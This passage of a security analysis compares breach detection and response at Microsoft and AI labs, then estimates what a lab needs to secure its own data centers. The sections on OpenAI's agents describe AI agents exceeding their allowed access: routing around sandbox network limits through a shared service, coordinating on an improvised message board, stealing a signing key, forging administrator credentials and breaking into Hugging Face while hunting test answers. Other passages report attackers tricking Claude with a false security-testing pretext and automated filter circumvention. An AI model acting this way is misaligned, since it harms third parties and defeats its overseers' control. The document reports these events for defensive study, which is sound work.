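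None of those teams found out how Storm-0558 got the key, partly because Microsoft no longer had the necessary logs. The group had broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through an engineer whose company Microsoft had recently bought. Microsoft suspects that this breach is connected to the key theft but has no direct evidence. If the group did take the key then, the theft went unnoticed for around two years, and the 31 days cover only the time it took someone to notice that the key was being used.

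Victims also struggled to investigate. Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the attackers had first taken data on June 21, but logs later showed access from June 6. Microsoft could start detailed logging for the department, but it had not kept the older records because the department hadn't paid for them. A lab that rents its machines could have the same problem after a break-in unless its contract specifies which logs the provider keeps and for how long.

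### The Board's judgment of Microsoft

Microsoft announced the break-in on July 11, 2023. In September, it published a statement saying the key had probably leaked into a file saved when a computer crashed. Microsoft soon realized it had found no such file containing the key. It told the Board so in November but did not correct the public statement until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft had considered the errors immaterial. The Board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found and fixed the cause could not judge their own risk.

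The Board concluded that the break-in "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It based these conclusions on the whole series of errors and on Microsoft's failure to notice the loss of its most important keys. It also found that other cloud companies had controls Microsoft lacked.

Google's were the most relevant. Where possible, Google records every token it issues in a database, so a server accepts a token only if

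Verify(public key, token, signature) = true **and** the token is in the database

A thief with the signing key can satisfy the first condition but not the second. Amazon's system derives narrowly limited signing keys instead of using tokens of this kind, and each signature authorizes only one specific action.

Google redesigned its system after hackers broke into its network in 2009, in a campaign that security researchers link to Storm-0558. Oracle, whose cloud is much smaller than Microsoft's, also had a design that resists forged tokens. Size was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for good protection here, so "the hyperscalers" is too broad a category for judging how well a company protects its keys.

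The credential services described earlier also depend on signing keys, so a lab that releases weights only to machines with valid certificates needs to protect the key that signs those certificates as carefully as the weights. The Board advised cloud companies to keep signing keys in isolated systems, log all access to them, and retain those logs while a key is in use and for at least two years afterward. A lab can adopt all three measures without a hyperscaler's budget.

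### Midnight Blizzard

Midnight Blizzard (APT29), the Russian intelligence group whose 2025 campaign Amazon disrupted, broke into Microsoft's own email later in 2023. Microsoft (2024) dates the entry to late November and says its security team detected the attack on January 12, 2024, about seven weeks later. Microsoft announced it on January 19.

The attackers got in by trying common passwords on many accounts until one worked. According to TechTarget's *Microsoft*, that account belonged to an old test environment and had no second sign-in step, such as a code sent to a phone. They used the account's permissions to read a small share of Microsoft's corporate email, including senior leaders' messages. In March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the group was using information from those emails to get into other systems, including some of the company's source code repositories.

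Microsoft detected this attack itself and disclosed it within a week, a better response than in the Storm-0558 case. But one of the simplest known attacks had succeeded against a company that sees more sign-ins than almost any other. In guidance published that month, *Midnight Blizzard* (2024), Microsoft said its rules would require the second sign-in step if a team set up the same test environment today. Microsoft presumably had these rules before it had applied them to every old system. A lab that opens a new site starts without old systems of this kind.

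Two foreign intelligence operations got into Microsoft's systems within seven months. This is evidence that hyperscalers do not reliably keep states out. But both groups were after email, and neither case shows how well Azure's server hardware would have resisted an attack.

### The 2025 Entra ID flaw

The third Microsoft case was a flaw with no known victims. Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, found a way to take over any organization's account in Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service, and reported it on July 14, 2025. Microsoft fixed it worldwide within three days, added more protections on August 6 and published a short notice on September 4, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

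The flaw again involved tokens. Microsoft's services used special internal tokens to act on behalf of users, and one old interface failed to check which organization a token came from. With a token from his own test account, Mollema could pose as an administrator in any other organization. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* explains that this administrator could then create new identities and extend the access to Azure. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the public record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

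Microsoft said it found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw. That is only moderately reassuring, because Mollema found that Microsoft kept no log when it issued these tokens, and that reading another organization's data left no trace in that organization's logs. It is also unclear how long the flaw had existed.

Microsoft deserves credit for the speed of the repair. It wrote the fix and installed it everywhere in three days, and customers had to do nothing. By contrast, Lenovo's update for AMI's BMC flaw came 37 days after AMI's fix. Central control makes a single mistake dangerous for every customer, but it also lets one team repair it for everyone. A lab that writes its own credential service would have the same control on a small scale, but it wouldn't have thousands of outside researchers like Mollema looking for its mistakes.

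### Microsoft's reforms

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, after Storm-0558, and expanded it following the Board's report. In the change most relevant to that break-in, the company has moved the keys that sign tokens for consumer and business accounts into protected hardware and now replaces them automatically, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025). If this works as described, it closes the gap that let attackers open mailboxes with a seven-year-old key.

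Progress on the rest has been slower. Microsoft sets the program's objectives and rates its own progress on them. In April 2025, it said five of the 28 objectives were nearly complete and 11 others had made significant progress, SecurityWeek reported. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as close and 12 as having made significant progress. If the program still has 28 objectives, the other ten had not made significant progress after more than two and a half years.

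Outsiders disagree about how much Microsoft has changed. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen significant effort to replace outdated systems and improve basic security. He had been a member of the Board, so he had little reason to flatter Microsoft. Practical 365's *Death by Token* pointed out that the Entra ID flaw went unnoticed throughout the reform program, even though the program focused on identity systems.

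In September 2025, US Senator Ron Wyden called for a Federal Trade Commission investigation of Microsoft over what he described as its "culture of negligent cybersecurity", according to MLex's *Microsoft's 'dangerous' government software merits US FTC investigation, Wyden says* (2025). His complaint mainly concerned older software that ransomware gangs had exploited at a hospital company, so it has less bearing on Azure. Schneier's *On Microsoft’s Lousy Cloud Security* (2026) highlights a ProPublica investigation of one of Microsoft's government clouds. Federal reviewers had complained that poor documentation kept them from assessing the cloud's security with confidence, but the government approved it with a warning to agencies.

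Uren (2026, *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future*) thinks Microsoft took security seriously only while the government pressed it to. He fears that a change of security chief in February 2026 marked a return to selling security products instead of making products secure. This is a columnist's reading of an announcement, and the July progress report suggests the security work has at least continued. Uren also notes that the Trump administration has disbanded the Board. The next large breach at a hyperscaler or lab may therefore get no outside review of similar depth.

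### OpenAI's 2023 breach

Labs have disclosed fewer break-ins than hyperscalers, and one became public only through the press. Early in 2023, a hacker stole details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an internal forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where the company built and stored its models. *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (Metz, 2024), a New York Times article, revealed the breach in July 2024.

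In April 2023, OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the break-in but did not inform the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners, and believed he was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. The public does not know who discovered the break-in or how long the hacker had access, so outsiders cannot judge how well OpenAI detected it.

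OpenAI's handling compares badly with Microsoft's. The public learned of the breach about 15 months after employees did, and outsiders could not check OpenAI's belief about who was responsible. Other labs also got no public warning, though the same person might have targeted them next. OpenAI's practice seems to have improved since, because by 2025 it was sharing phishing attackers' methods with other labs, but those attacks had failed, which makes them easier to disclose than a successful breach.

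### Anthropic and the GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group it calls GTG-1002 was using its Claude models to break into other organizations. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers had tricked Claude into treating the work as legitimate security testing. They targeted about 30 organizations and succeeded in a few cases. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, closed the accounts involved and notified victims and authorities. In November, it published its account in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and said it had expanded its tools for detecting such misuse.

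The hackers were Anthropic's customers, as APT29 had been Amazon's, and did not break into Anthropic itself. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, so its records showed much of the operation as it happened. As more attackers rely on AI models, labs will be able to observe their methods in a way hyperscalers can't, at least until attackers switch to models they can run themselves.

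Anthropic has not said when the campaign began, so the time to detection is unknown. Security researchers complained that it published no addresses or files that other defenders could search for. A lab that is good at spotting hostile customers may not be good at spotting an intruder in its own cluster, because different staff handle each task using different data.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

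The most detailed lab case is a breach by OpenAI's own models. In 2026, OpenAI was training and testing models as agents on tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers, many of which had no internet access. However, they could get software from a shared internal service that could reach the internet, and they learned to send requests through it and leave messages for one another on it. In July, they used this access to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to a test.

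OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) together show how many chances OpenAI had to stop this:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- **June 27:** A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents' activity. On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop.
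- **July 5:** After the agents overloaded the shared service and it failed, security staff opened an incident. They removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service.
- **July 8:** OpenAI finished the rebuild and restarted its tests. The agents regained internet access the same day.
- **July 11:** The agents got into Hugging Face's servers.
- **July 19:** An alert about unusual use of credentials led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests.

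OpenAI's staff and tools detected the problem early, but the company did not act on the warnings. The people who led the July 5 response did not know about the message board, which colleagues had seen more than a month earlier. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats the missed warnings as failures of monitoring and governance. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. More decoys or a larger intelligence team would not have helped, but OpenAI would probably have benefited from a rule that any unauthorized internet access stops a test until someone senior has reviewed it.

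The on-call staff had a hard call to make because OpenAI had asked these models to exploit flaws, so an alert about exploitation might have looked like the test working as intended. But the agents were far from stealthy. They wrote messages where staff could read them and caused an outage. An intelligence service would try to avoid both, so it is worrying that an effective response took 54 days from the first unauthorized internet access.

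### What the agents could reach

The break-in also shows how a network limit can fail. OpenAI had blocked the sandboxes' direct internet access but left them connected to a service that could reach the internet. The SL5 Standard's limit on outgoing data would have the same gap if it didn't cover a shared software service. A lab can test for this by trying to send harmless data out of a sealed cluster through every shared service, and repeating the test whenever it adds a service.

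Inside OpenAI, the agents gained administrator access to a research cluster that supported its virtual machines. According to Axios, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A human attacker with those credentials might first have tried to stop the tool from detecting the intrusion.

On July 13, the agents also stole the shared service's signing key and used it to forge administrator credentials, much as Storm-0558 had forged tokens. On July 19, in a separate test, another OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and made itself a new administrator credential. Neither the hyperscaler that Storm-0558 breached nor the frontier lab noticed it had lost control of a signing key until someone had used it.

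Hugging Face, which is far smaller than any hyperscaler, responded faster than OpenAI. It disclosed the attack on July 16, five days after the agents got into its servers, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI realized on July 20 that it was involved, after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement the next day. But the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

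OpenAI has since locked away the model most responsible, delayed some training and begun building more isolated sandboxes with less internet access. It is also using more computing power to monitor the agents' written reasoning so that it can intervene sooner. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings. Two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own study of the agents' behavior, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their study therefore did not cover the warnings in May and June or the alert of July 19, which are the events most relevant to assessing OpenAI's detection.

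Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during testing. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations in tests going back to April, at least three months earlier (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

### Comparing the cases

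| Case | Entry | Who noticed | Time to detection | From detection to public disclosure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558, Microsoft | May 15, 2023, or earlier | The State Department, a customer | 31 days from first known use of the key | 26 days | Automatic replacement of signing keys, now in protected hardware |
| Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft | Late November 2023 | Microsoft | About 7 weeks | 7 days | Stricter sign-in rules for test environments |
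| Entra ID flaw, Microsoft | None known | An outside researcher | Unknown | 52 days | Fix within 3 days, old tokens phased out |
| Forum breach, OpenAI | Early 2023 | Not public | Not public | At least 15 months, through the press | Not public |
| GTG-1002, Anthropic's customers | Not public | Anthropic | Not public | About 2 months | Better detection of misuse |
| Agents inside OpenAI | May 26, 2026 | OpenAI staff, then its monitoring tools | Days to first sighting, 54 days to the decisive alert | 2 days from the decisive alert | More isolation and monitoring |
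| Agents at Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | Hugging Face | 5 days at most | 5 days at most | Stolen credentials canceled |

The hyperscaler had no clear advantage in detection time. Microsoft took about seven weeks to notice a state intruder in its email, and OpenAI took nearly eight to act on agents in its research systems. Microsoft's advantage was in its response, because once it knew, it found victims across the world and repaired a flaw everywhere within days. A lab needs that ability less because it has only its own systems to search and repair.

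Still, these cases are too few to show whether hyperscalers or labs are better at detecting breaches. All three hyperscaler cases come from Microsoft, and no outside body has published a comparable study of a recent breach at Google or Amazon. The Board's findings suggest that Google and Amazon protected their sign-in systems better than Microsoft did in 2023, so Microsoft's record may understate what a hyperscaler can do.

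A longer list of breaches is weak evidence of worse security, because hyperscalers have far more employees, customers and old systems for attackers to try, and nobody publishes how many attacks each company stopped. In a hypothetical case, a hyperscaler faces 10,000 serious attempts in a year and stops 99.9 percent of them, while a lab faces 100 and stops 97 percent. The hyperscaler has ten breaches and the lab has three, although each attempt against the lab was 30 times as likely to succeed.

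The companies also have different duties to disclose breaches. Since December 2023, companies listed on US stock markets, including Microsoft, have generally had to report a breach within four business days of deciding that it is important to investors. The rule did not apply to OpenAI in 2023, when it kept the forum breach private. Other labs may also have had breaches that no reporter has uncovered. Anthropic will take on the duty once its shares are listed, which should make its record easier to compare with Microsoft's.

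Only the agents at OpenAI got deep into a lab's research infrastructure, and they started inside it. The other attackers went after email, a discussion forum or outside organizations. We can therefore learn a lot from these cases about passwords, tokens and signing keys, any of which could lead an intruder to a training cluster, but almost nothing about firmware. An implant in a BMC or a network card is also the kind of breach least likely to be listed, because the owner may never find it.

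## What a lab can buy, hire or build, and how long it takes

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to improve security. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers left model training to help, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had met them by early summer, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

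Anthropic says its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, its internal services verify one another's identity, and fewer people and programs have standing access to systems that hold model weights. It also admits that the effort overlooked model testing, where the break-ins it disclosed in July began. The changes Anthropic listed involve software and access rules rather than firmware or buildings, so a lab can make changes like these within months.

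Anthropic expects that work to take longer. On October 19, it added goals for data center physical security and platform security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, because both matter more as it builds its own sites. It aims to make "a strong majority" of the security improvements on its list by July 1, 2027.

### How long hardware projects have taken

Google introduced Titan in 2017 and Microsoft shared the Cerberus design the same year, but those dates don't show how long either chip took to develop or to reach a whole fleet. OpenTitan took seven years to reach a product on sale. Amazon's date is a better guide to rollout, because every type of EC2 server launched since the start of 2018 has used Nitro. Older servers would still have stayed in use for years, a delay that a lab opening a new site avoids.

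OpenAI has moved faster with Jalapeño, its own accelerator for inference (running finished models). OpenAI (2026) says the chip took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, put it at about 16 months, counting from the first hires in mid-2024. They expect production to increase during 2027, with most of the output late in the year. That would be about three years from the first hires to large numbers of chips.

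Google began developing TPUs in 2013, Amazon launched its first AI chip in 2018, and Microsoft started its own program around 2019, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI started up to 11 years after them and already has a working chip, so a long head start in hardware may matter less than it seems. But OpenAI had help from Broadcom, which turned the design into a manufacturable chip, and from Celestica, which worked on the boards and racks. A lab can't outsource the daily operation of its fleet as easily as it can outsource this hardware work.

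### Eight capabilities compared

The estimates below are rough judgments that assume a well-funded lab has chosen its site and main suppliers. Several of the projects can run at the same time.

| Capability | Most practical route | What the lab still lacks | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust in chips | Buy chips that have one, or design it into the lab's own | Control over a supplier's design, or outside testing of its own | Delivery time for existing products; about three years for a lab's own chip in volume, from Shan and colleagues' dates for Jalapeño |
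| Board design | Pay a manufacturer to build to the lab's specification | Source code and signing rights, unless the contract includes them | About two years, from Jalapeño's first hires to a rack-scale test (Shan and colleagues) |
| Firmware signing and revocation | Build, with manufacturers' agreement | The power to fix other companies' firmware | 12 to 18 months (estimate) |
| Fleet attestation | Build, with staff who have done it before | Experience with rare faults | 12 to 24 months (estimate) |
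| Vulnerability research | Hire a small team and give it AI models | Guaranteed early warning from chipmakers | 6 to 12 months (estimate) |
| Threat intelligence | Buy a feed and hire a few analysts | A direct view of attacks on other companies | Weeks for the feed, about 6 months for the analysts (estimate) |
| Incident response | Hire a core team and sign a retainer | Practice in large emergencies | Weeks for the retainer, 6 to 12 months for a team on duty at all hours (estimate) |
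| Physical security staff | Hire managers and contract guards | Authority over a landlord's staff, unless the lease grants it | 3 to 6 months for guards (estimate) |

Chips and boards have the longest lead times, but a lab can avoid most of the wait by buying existing products. It can't do the same for fleet attestation and revocation, which have to fit its own scheduler, repair process and list of approved firmware.

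### Building the system that excludes bad machines

In its job posting *Data Center Security Engineer*, Anthropic says it wants its data center security team to provide "the same security interface a hyperscaler would". It describes this as new work and acknowledges that many security rules still depend on people following procedures.

Together, the features Anthropic wants would handle a server with a broken network card roughly like this:

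1. Software stops giving the server work, cancels its credentials and cuts it off from the network.
2. A work order allows a technician to enter the area and open that server.
3. The technician installs a card from a supplier that has recorded who has handled it.
4. A sensor detects that someone has opened the server's case, and the software checks that a work order allowed it.
5. The server passes attestation with the new card and only then receives credentials and work.

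This would prevent a technician from returning a machine to service just by reporting that it is ready. It would also make the stolen or doctored parts that worry Guo and Tomlinson harder to slip in during a repair.

Each step is simple, but together they connect the scheduler, the certificate authority, the door locks and the suppliers' records, and a mistake can idle a whole cluster. Suppose a cluster of 12,500 servers has 50 repairs a day, and the checks wrongly reject 5 percent of the repaired machines. If staff need two days to clear each one, only 5 servers (50 × 0.05 × 2) are idle at any time. But if someone forgets to approve a firmware version that a third of the cluster runs, the checks could shut out more than 4,000 servers at once. A lab therefore has to test the system thoroughly before letting it act automatically, and this testing takes up a large part of the estimated 12 to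 24 months.

People may also work around the checks. Anthropic warns against creating "friction that gets routed around". The companies that operate its sites will carry out many of the repairs, so their technicians will have to accept delays imposed by another company's software.

Server buyers usually depend on the manufacturer to sign firmware, but Anthropic is trying to avoid this. Anthropic's *Platform Security Engineering* advertised for a founding team to take responsibility for the OpenBMC-based firmware across its servers, including start-up checks, updates and protection against rollback to old versions. If server makers accept its signing keys, Anthropic could fix BMC flaws itself, but it would also have to protect those keys.

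Microsoft's experience is a rough guide to how long the key management could take. It launched its security reforms in November 2023 and reported 17 months later that it was automatically replacing its token-signing keys. Microsoft had to avoid disrupting a huge existing service, while Anthropic can start fresh but has to hire much of the team first.

### Staff and money

Anthropic is hiring a manager for work that cloud providers "used to abstract away", according to its job posting *Engineering Manager, Hardware Platform Security*, republished on a jobs site. The manager would lead engineers working on firmware, operating systems and attestation, and coordinate contractors and suppliers' engineers. A lab can therefore use outside engineers for some of the work while keeping the design decisions. Anthropic also tells applicants to expect "a scope that is broader than the headcount", which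 suggests that the team is small for its task.

Anthropic offered a salary of $485,000 to $625,000 for the manager and $405,000 for an OpenBMC engineer. OpenAI offered $293,000 to $490,000 plus equity for a hardware platform security architect, who would work with chip factories and test facilities on secure chips.

Even so, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If a lab employed 60 such specialists at $1 million each per year, including equity and overhead, the team would cost $60 million a year. Anthropic's $125.2 billion in data center rent averages about $25 billion a year over five years, so the team would cost about 0.25% of the rent.

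Experienced people are harder to find. For its fleet management role, Anthropic asks for at least eight years of experience "at hyperscaler scale", and few companies operate at that scale. A new hire from Google may know which mistakes to avoid but can't bring Google's software, supplier agreements or trained colleagues.

Anthropic has already recruited people who built data centers for Google. Brett Rogers did so for six years, and Winnie Leung had more than 20 years of experience at Google, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure*. They should help Anthropic obtain sites and get them running, but The Decoder doesn't describe either as a security specialist, so their hiring is weak evidence that Anthropic has acquired Google's knowledge of firmware.

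Microsoft said that by April 2025 it had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months into its Secure Future Initiative, or about 31,000 engineer-years. Anthropic's 150 reassigned engineers would have contributed about 38 engineer-years if they all stayed for three months. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's permanent security staff, and Microsoft has to protect products used around the world. A lab needs enough specialists for every kind of hardware it runs, but it doesn't need to match Microsoft's total.

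### Analysts, responders and guards

Threat intelligence is the easiest capability to buy, but a lab needs analysts who can connect a feed to its own systems. *Team Pillars*, a guide for job applicants attributed to Anthropic but found on an unofficial website, describes an internal team that investigates incidents and gathers intelligence. If the guide is genuine, Anthropic already has the people who would use a purchased feed.

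An incident response team has a minimum size because attacks can come at any hour. A year has 8,760 hours, and one person works about 1,840 of them after weekends and leave. Having one responder on duty at all times therefore takes 8,760 / 1,840 ≈ 4.8 people, and having two takes about ten. A large lab can easily afford this, but the responders also need permission to stop a training run, which a contractor can't give them.

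The same arithmetic makes guards a much bigger commitment. A dozen sites, each with ten posts to fill at all hours, would need about 570 guards. Security companies can provide them, and Anthropic plans to use such contractors. It advertised for a *Lead, Data Center Security Operations (North America)* to manage guard companies, write security rules and investigate incidents at sites it owns and sites it shares with other operators. The advertisement described its data center security function as "still in build mode".

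OpenAI's job posting *Data Center Physical Security Systems Engineer* also seeks someone to set standards for the technology that protects its sites. Cameras and locks take months to install, but a lab needs a say in the building's design before construction starts. If it waits until the guards arrive to decide where technicians may enter, it may have to rebuild doors and walls.

### What OpenAI's own chip changes

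OpenAI presumably controls which firmware Jalapeño accepts. If OpenAI holds the signing keys, it can fix a flaw in the accelerator's firmware without waiting for Nvidia. In the earlier example of a fast operator with 12,500 servers, cutting the wait for a fix from 14 days to three would reduce exposure from 237,500 server-days to 100,000. OpenAI would have to write and test the fix itself, so three days is optimistic for a difficult flaw.

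The chip could also change whom OpenAI has to trust. Unlike a TPU, whose reports depend on Google, a Jalapeño chip could sign its reports with keys that trace back to OpenAI, even in a building that another company runs. This could matter soon, because Broadcom's chief executive said the two companies planned to deploy the chip in data centers "with Microsoft and other partners".

OpenAI's announcements of the Jalapeño chip don't describe its root of trust. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* noted that the companies gave few details at launch. Shan and colleagues later described the chip's cores, memory and network at length, but didn't explain how it checks its firmware. Jalapeño very likely has some such check, since accelerators normally do, but outsiders can't judge how good it is.

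OpenAI's job posting *Systems Software Engineer, Security, First Party Hardware* sought someone to lead work on roots of trust, firmware signing, attestation and protection against rollback to old firmware in its own hardware. The first version of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip went to the factory in November 2025, so a later hire can't change its circuits, but could still improve its firmware and key handling and influence the next chips. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that OpenAI was far along with a second generation and had begun planning a third. If OpenAI wants an accelerator that shuts out its host, as the SL5 Standard requires, it could add the feature in those generations.

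Even with Jalapeño, OpenAI still relies on other companies' firmware. Shan and colleagues describe a system of two racks, one with 128 accelerators and the other with 16 host machines, each with two AMD processors. The network switches use Broadcom chips. Cables across the front of the racks connect the hosts to the accelerators, and someone with physical access might be able to tap them. It is unclear whether OpenAI encrypts the traffic on them.

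The chip also isn't designed for training, so OpenAI will still train its models on hardware from Nvidia and others. Since OpenAI has no plans to sell Jalapeño, fewer outside researchers will be able to look for flaws in the chip.

Anthropic is further behind. In April 2026, it had no dedicated chip team or concrete design, according to a Reuters source cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*. Designing an advanced AI chip costs about half a billion dollars, according to Reuters' industry sources. Anthropic confirmed in August that it wanted to design chips in-house. If it started then and matched OpenAI's pace, it would have large numbers of its own chips around late 2029, so the data centers it is building now will open with other companies' accelerators.

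### Whether AI models reduce the staff a lab needs

AI models can do a growing share of the search for flaws. HD Moore's research on BMCs showed this for firmware. Anthropic built an automated system to get past the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and compared it with outsiders who had tried to do the same for rewards between April and September 2026. Anthropic reported that across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 cases and matched it in the other. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had weeks to months.

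Anthropic ran this comparison itself, and getting past a filter is different from breaking into a BMC. But if models make similar progress with firmware, a lab could examine purchased code it never had the staff to study.

Finding a flaw is only the start, because somebody still has to confirm it, fix it and install the fix without breaking anything. Let f be the share of a team's time now spent finding flaws, r the fraction of that time that models save, and k the number of flaws found compared with before. If the work after discovery stays the same for each flaw, the team's new workload, compared with its old one, is

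W = f(1 − r) + k(1 − f)

Suppose a team spends 30 percent of its time finding flaws and the rest handling the flaws it finds, and models cut the finding time by 90 percent. If the team finds as many flaws as before, its workload falls to 0.03 + 0.70 = 0.73 of what it was. If it finds twice as many, the workload rises to 0.03 + 1.40 = 1.43, and the lab needs more people. Models would then have to halve the remaining work per flaw to bring the workload back to 0.73.

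Anthropic has already had this problem with its training environments. Its automated checks flagged faulty environments faster than people could review and repair them, and reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic froze changes for about a month to rebuild the system. Most of the faults were errors in training tasks, not security flaws, but a security team that receives thousands of automated warnings could struggle in the same way.

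Anthropic's recruiting also suggests that it doesn't expect models to replace its specialists soon. Its job posting *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026) was for someone to find weaknesses in firmware and make sure they were fixed on machines in use and never returned. Experience using language models to automate such work was a preferred qualification, so Anthropic seems to want models to make each specialist more productive.

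Hyperscalers can use the same tools. Microsoft says AI is speeding up both its defenses and its attackers, who use frontier models to find flaws and combine them into attacks. Google has its own frontier models, and all three hyperscalers can fix firmware they wrote themselves. A lab may get to use its newest model first, but that advantage could last only until competitors release similar ones.

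A lab does benefit from having less to examine. In the earlier example, the lab had 36 components with their own firmware and the hyperscaler had 480. With the same computing budget, the lab could use about 13 times as much computing to study each component, which might compensate for a small research team.

### Mixed arrangements

Labs can use more than one arrangement. OpenAI has advertised for engineers who can apply the same standard for trustworthy host machines across providers and types of deployment. Anthropic wants its platform security manager to assess each new provider and recommend whether to use it.

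A lab could keep its weights at a hyperscaler and serve users from other sites. This can protect unreleased models and training checkpoints, but not the copies at the serving sites. If each site has a 1 percent chance per year of having its copy stolen, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft across 12 sites is about 11 percent per year. The lab could limit the damage by sending only released or smaller models to its less secure sites. Its most valuable weights would then stay in fewer places, although a competitor would run the machines that held them.

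Serving may also be easier for a lab to protect on its own than other workloads, judging by RAND's design for inference sites. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had tested key parts of its work in a prototype isolated environment, and it now plans to run inference in such environments "in the near future". Anthropic used the prototype mainly to measure how much productivity it would lose, and the prototype didn't include matching physical security. Research and training will probably take longer to isolate.

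A lab could also pay a hyperscaler to run security at the lab's own site. If Google ran the credential service for leased TPUs, for example, Anthropic might save a year or more of development. But Google already supplies the TPUs and has acted as guarantor for a data center in Louisiana, according to The Decoder. Relying on it for credentials as well would give one competitor a lot of influence over the site.

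A specialist cloud company would be less of a competitor, but it often depends on the same manufacturers as the lab for firmware fixes. Its technicians may be more useful to the lab than its security systems. Anthropic appears to be moving toward an arrangement in which outside operators repair the machines and Anthropic's software controls which ones return to service. The lab keeps the credentials and the approved firmware list, and the partner supplies technicians who can replace parts at any hour.

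The contract would have to give the lab the right, in an emergency, to isolate a machine immediately, stop the partner from wiping it, and send an investigator to the site. The lab also needs records of everyone who touched the machine.

Anthropic doesn't need all of this to work on the day its first site opens. Its cloud contracts run for years, so it can keep its most valuable weights on rented machines while it tests the new site with less sensitive work. But it will be under pressure to fill its expensive new data centers, because thousands of accelerators may sit idle or do less useful work for every month that a 245-megawatt site lacks a working security system.
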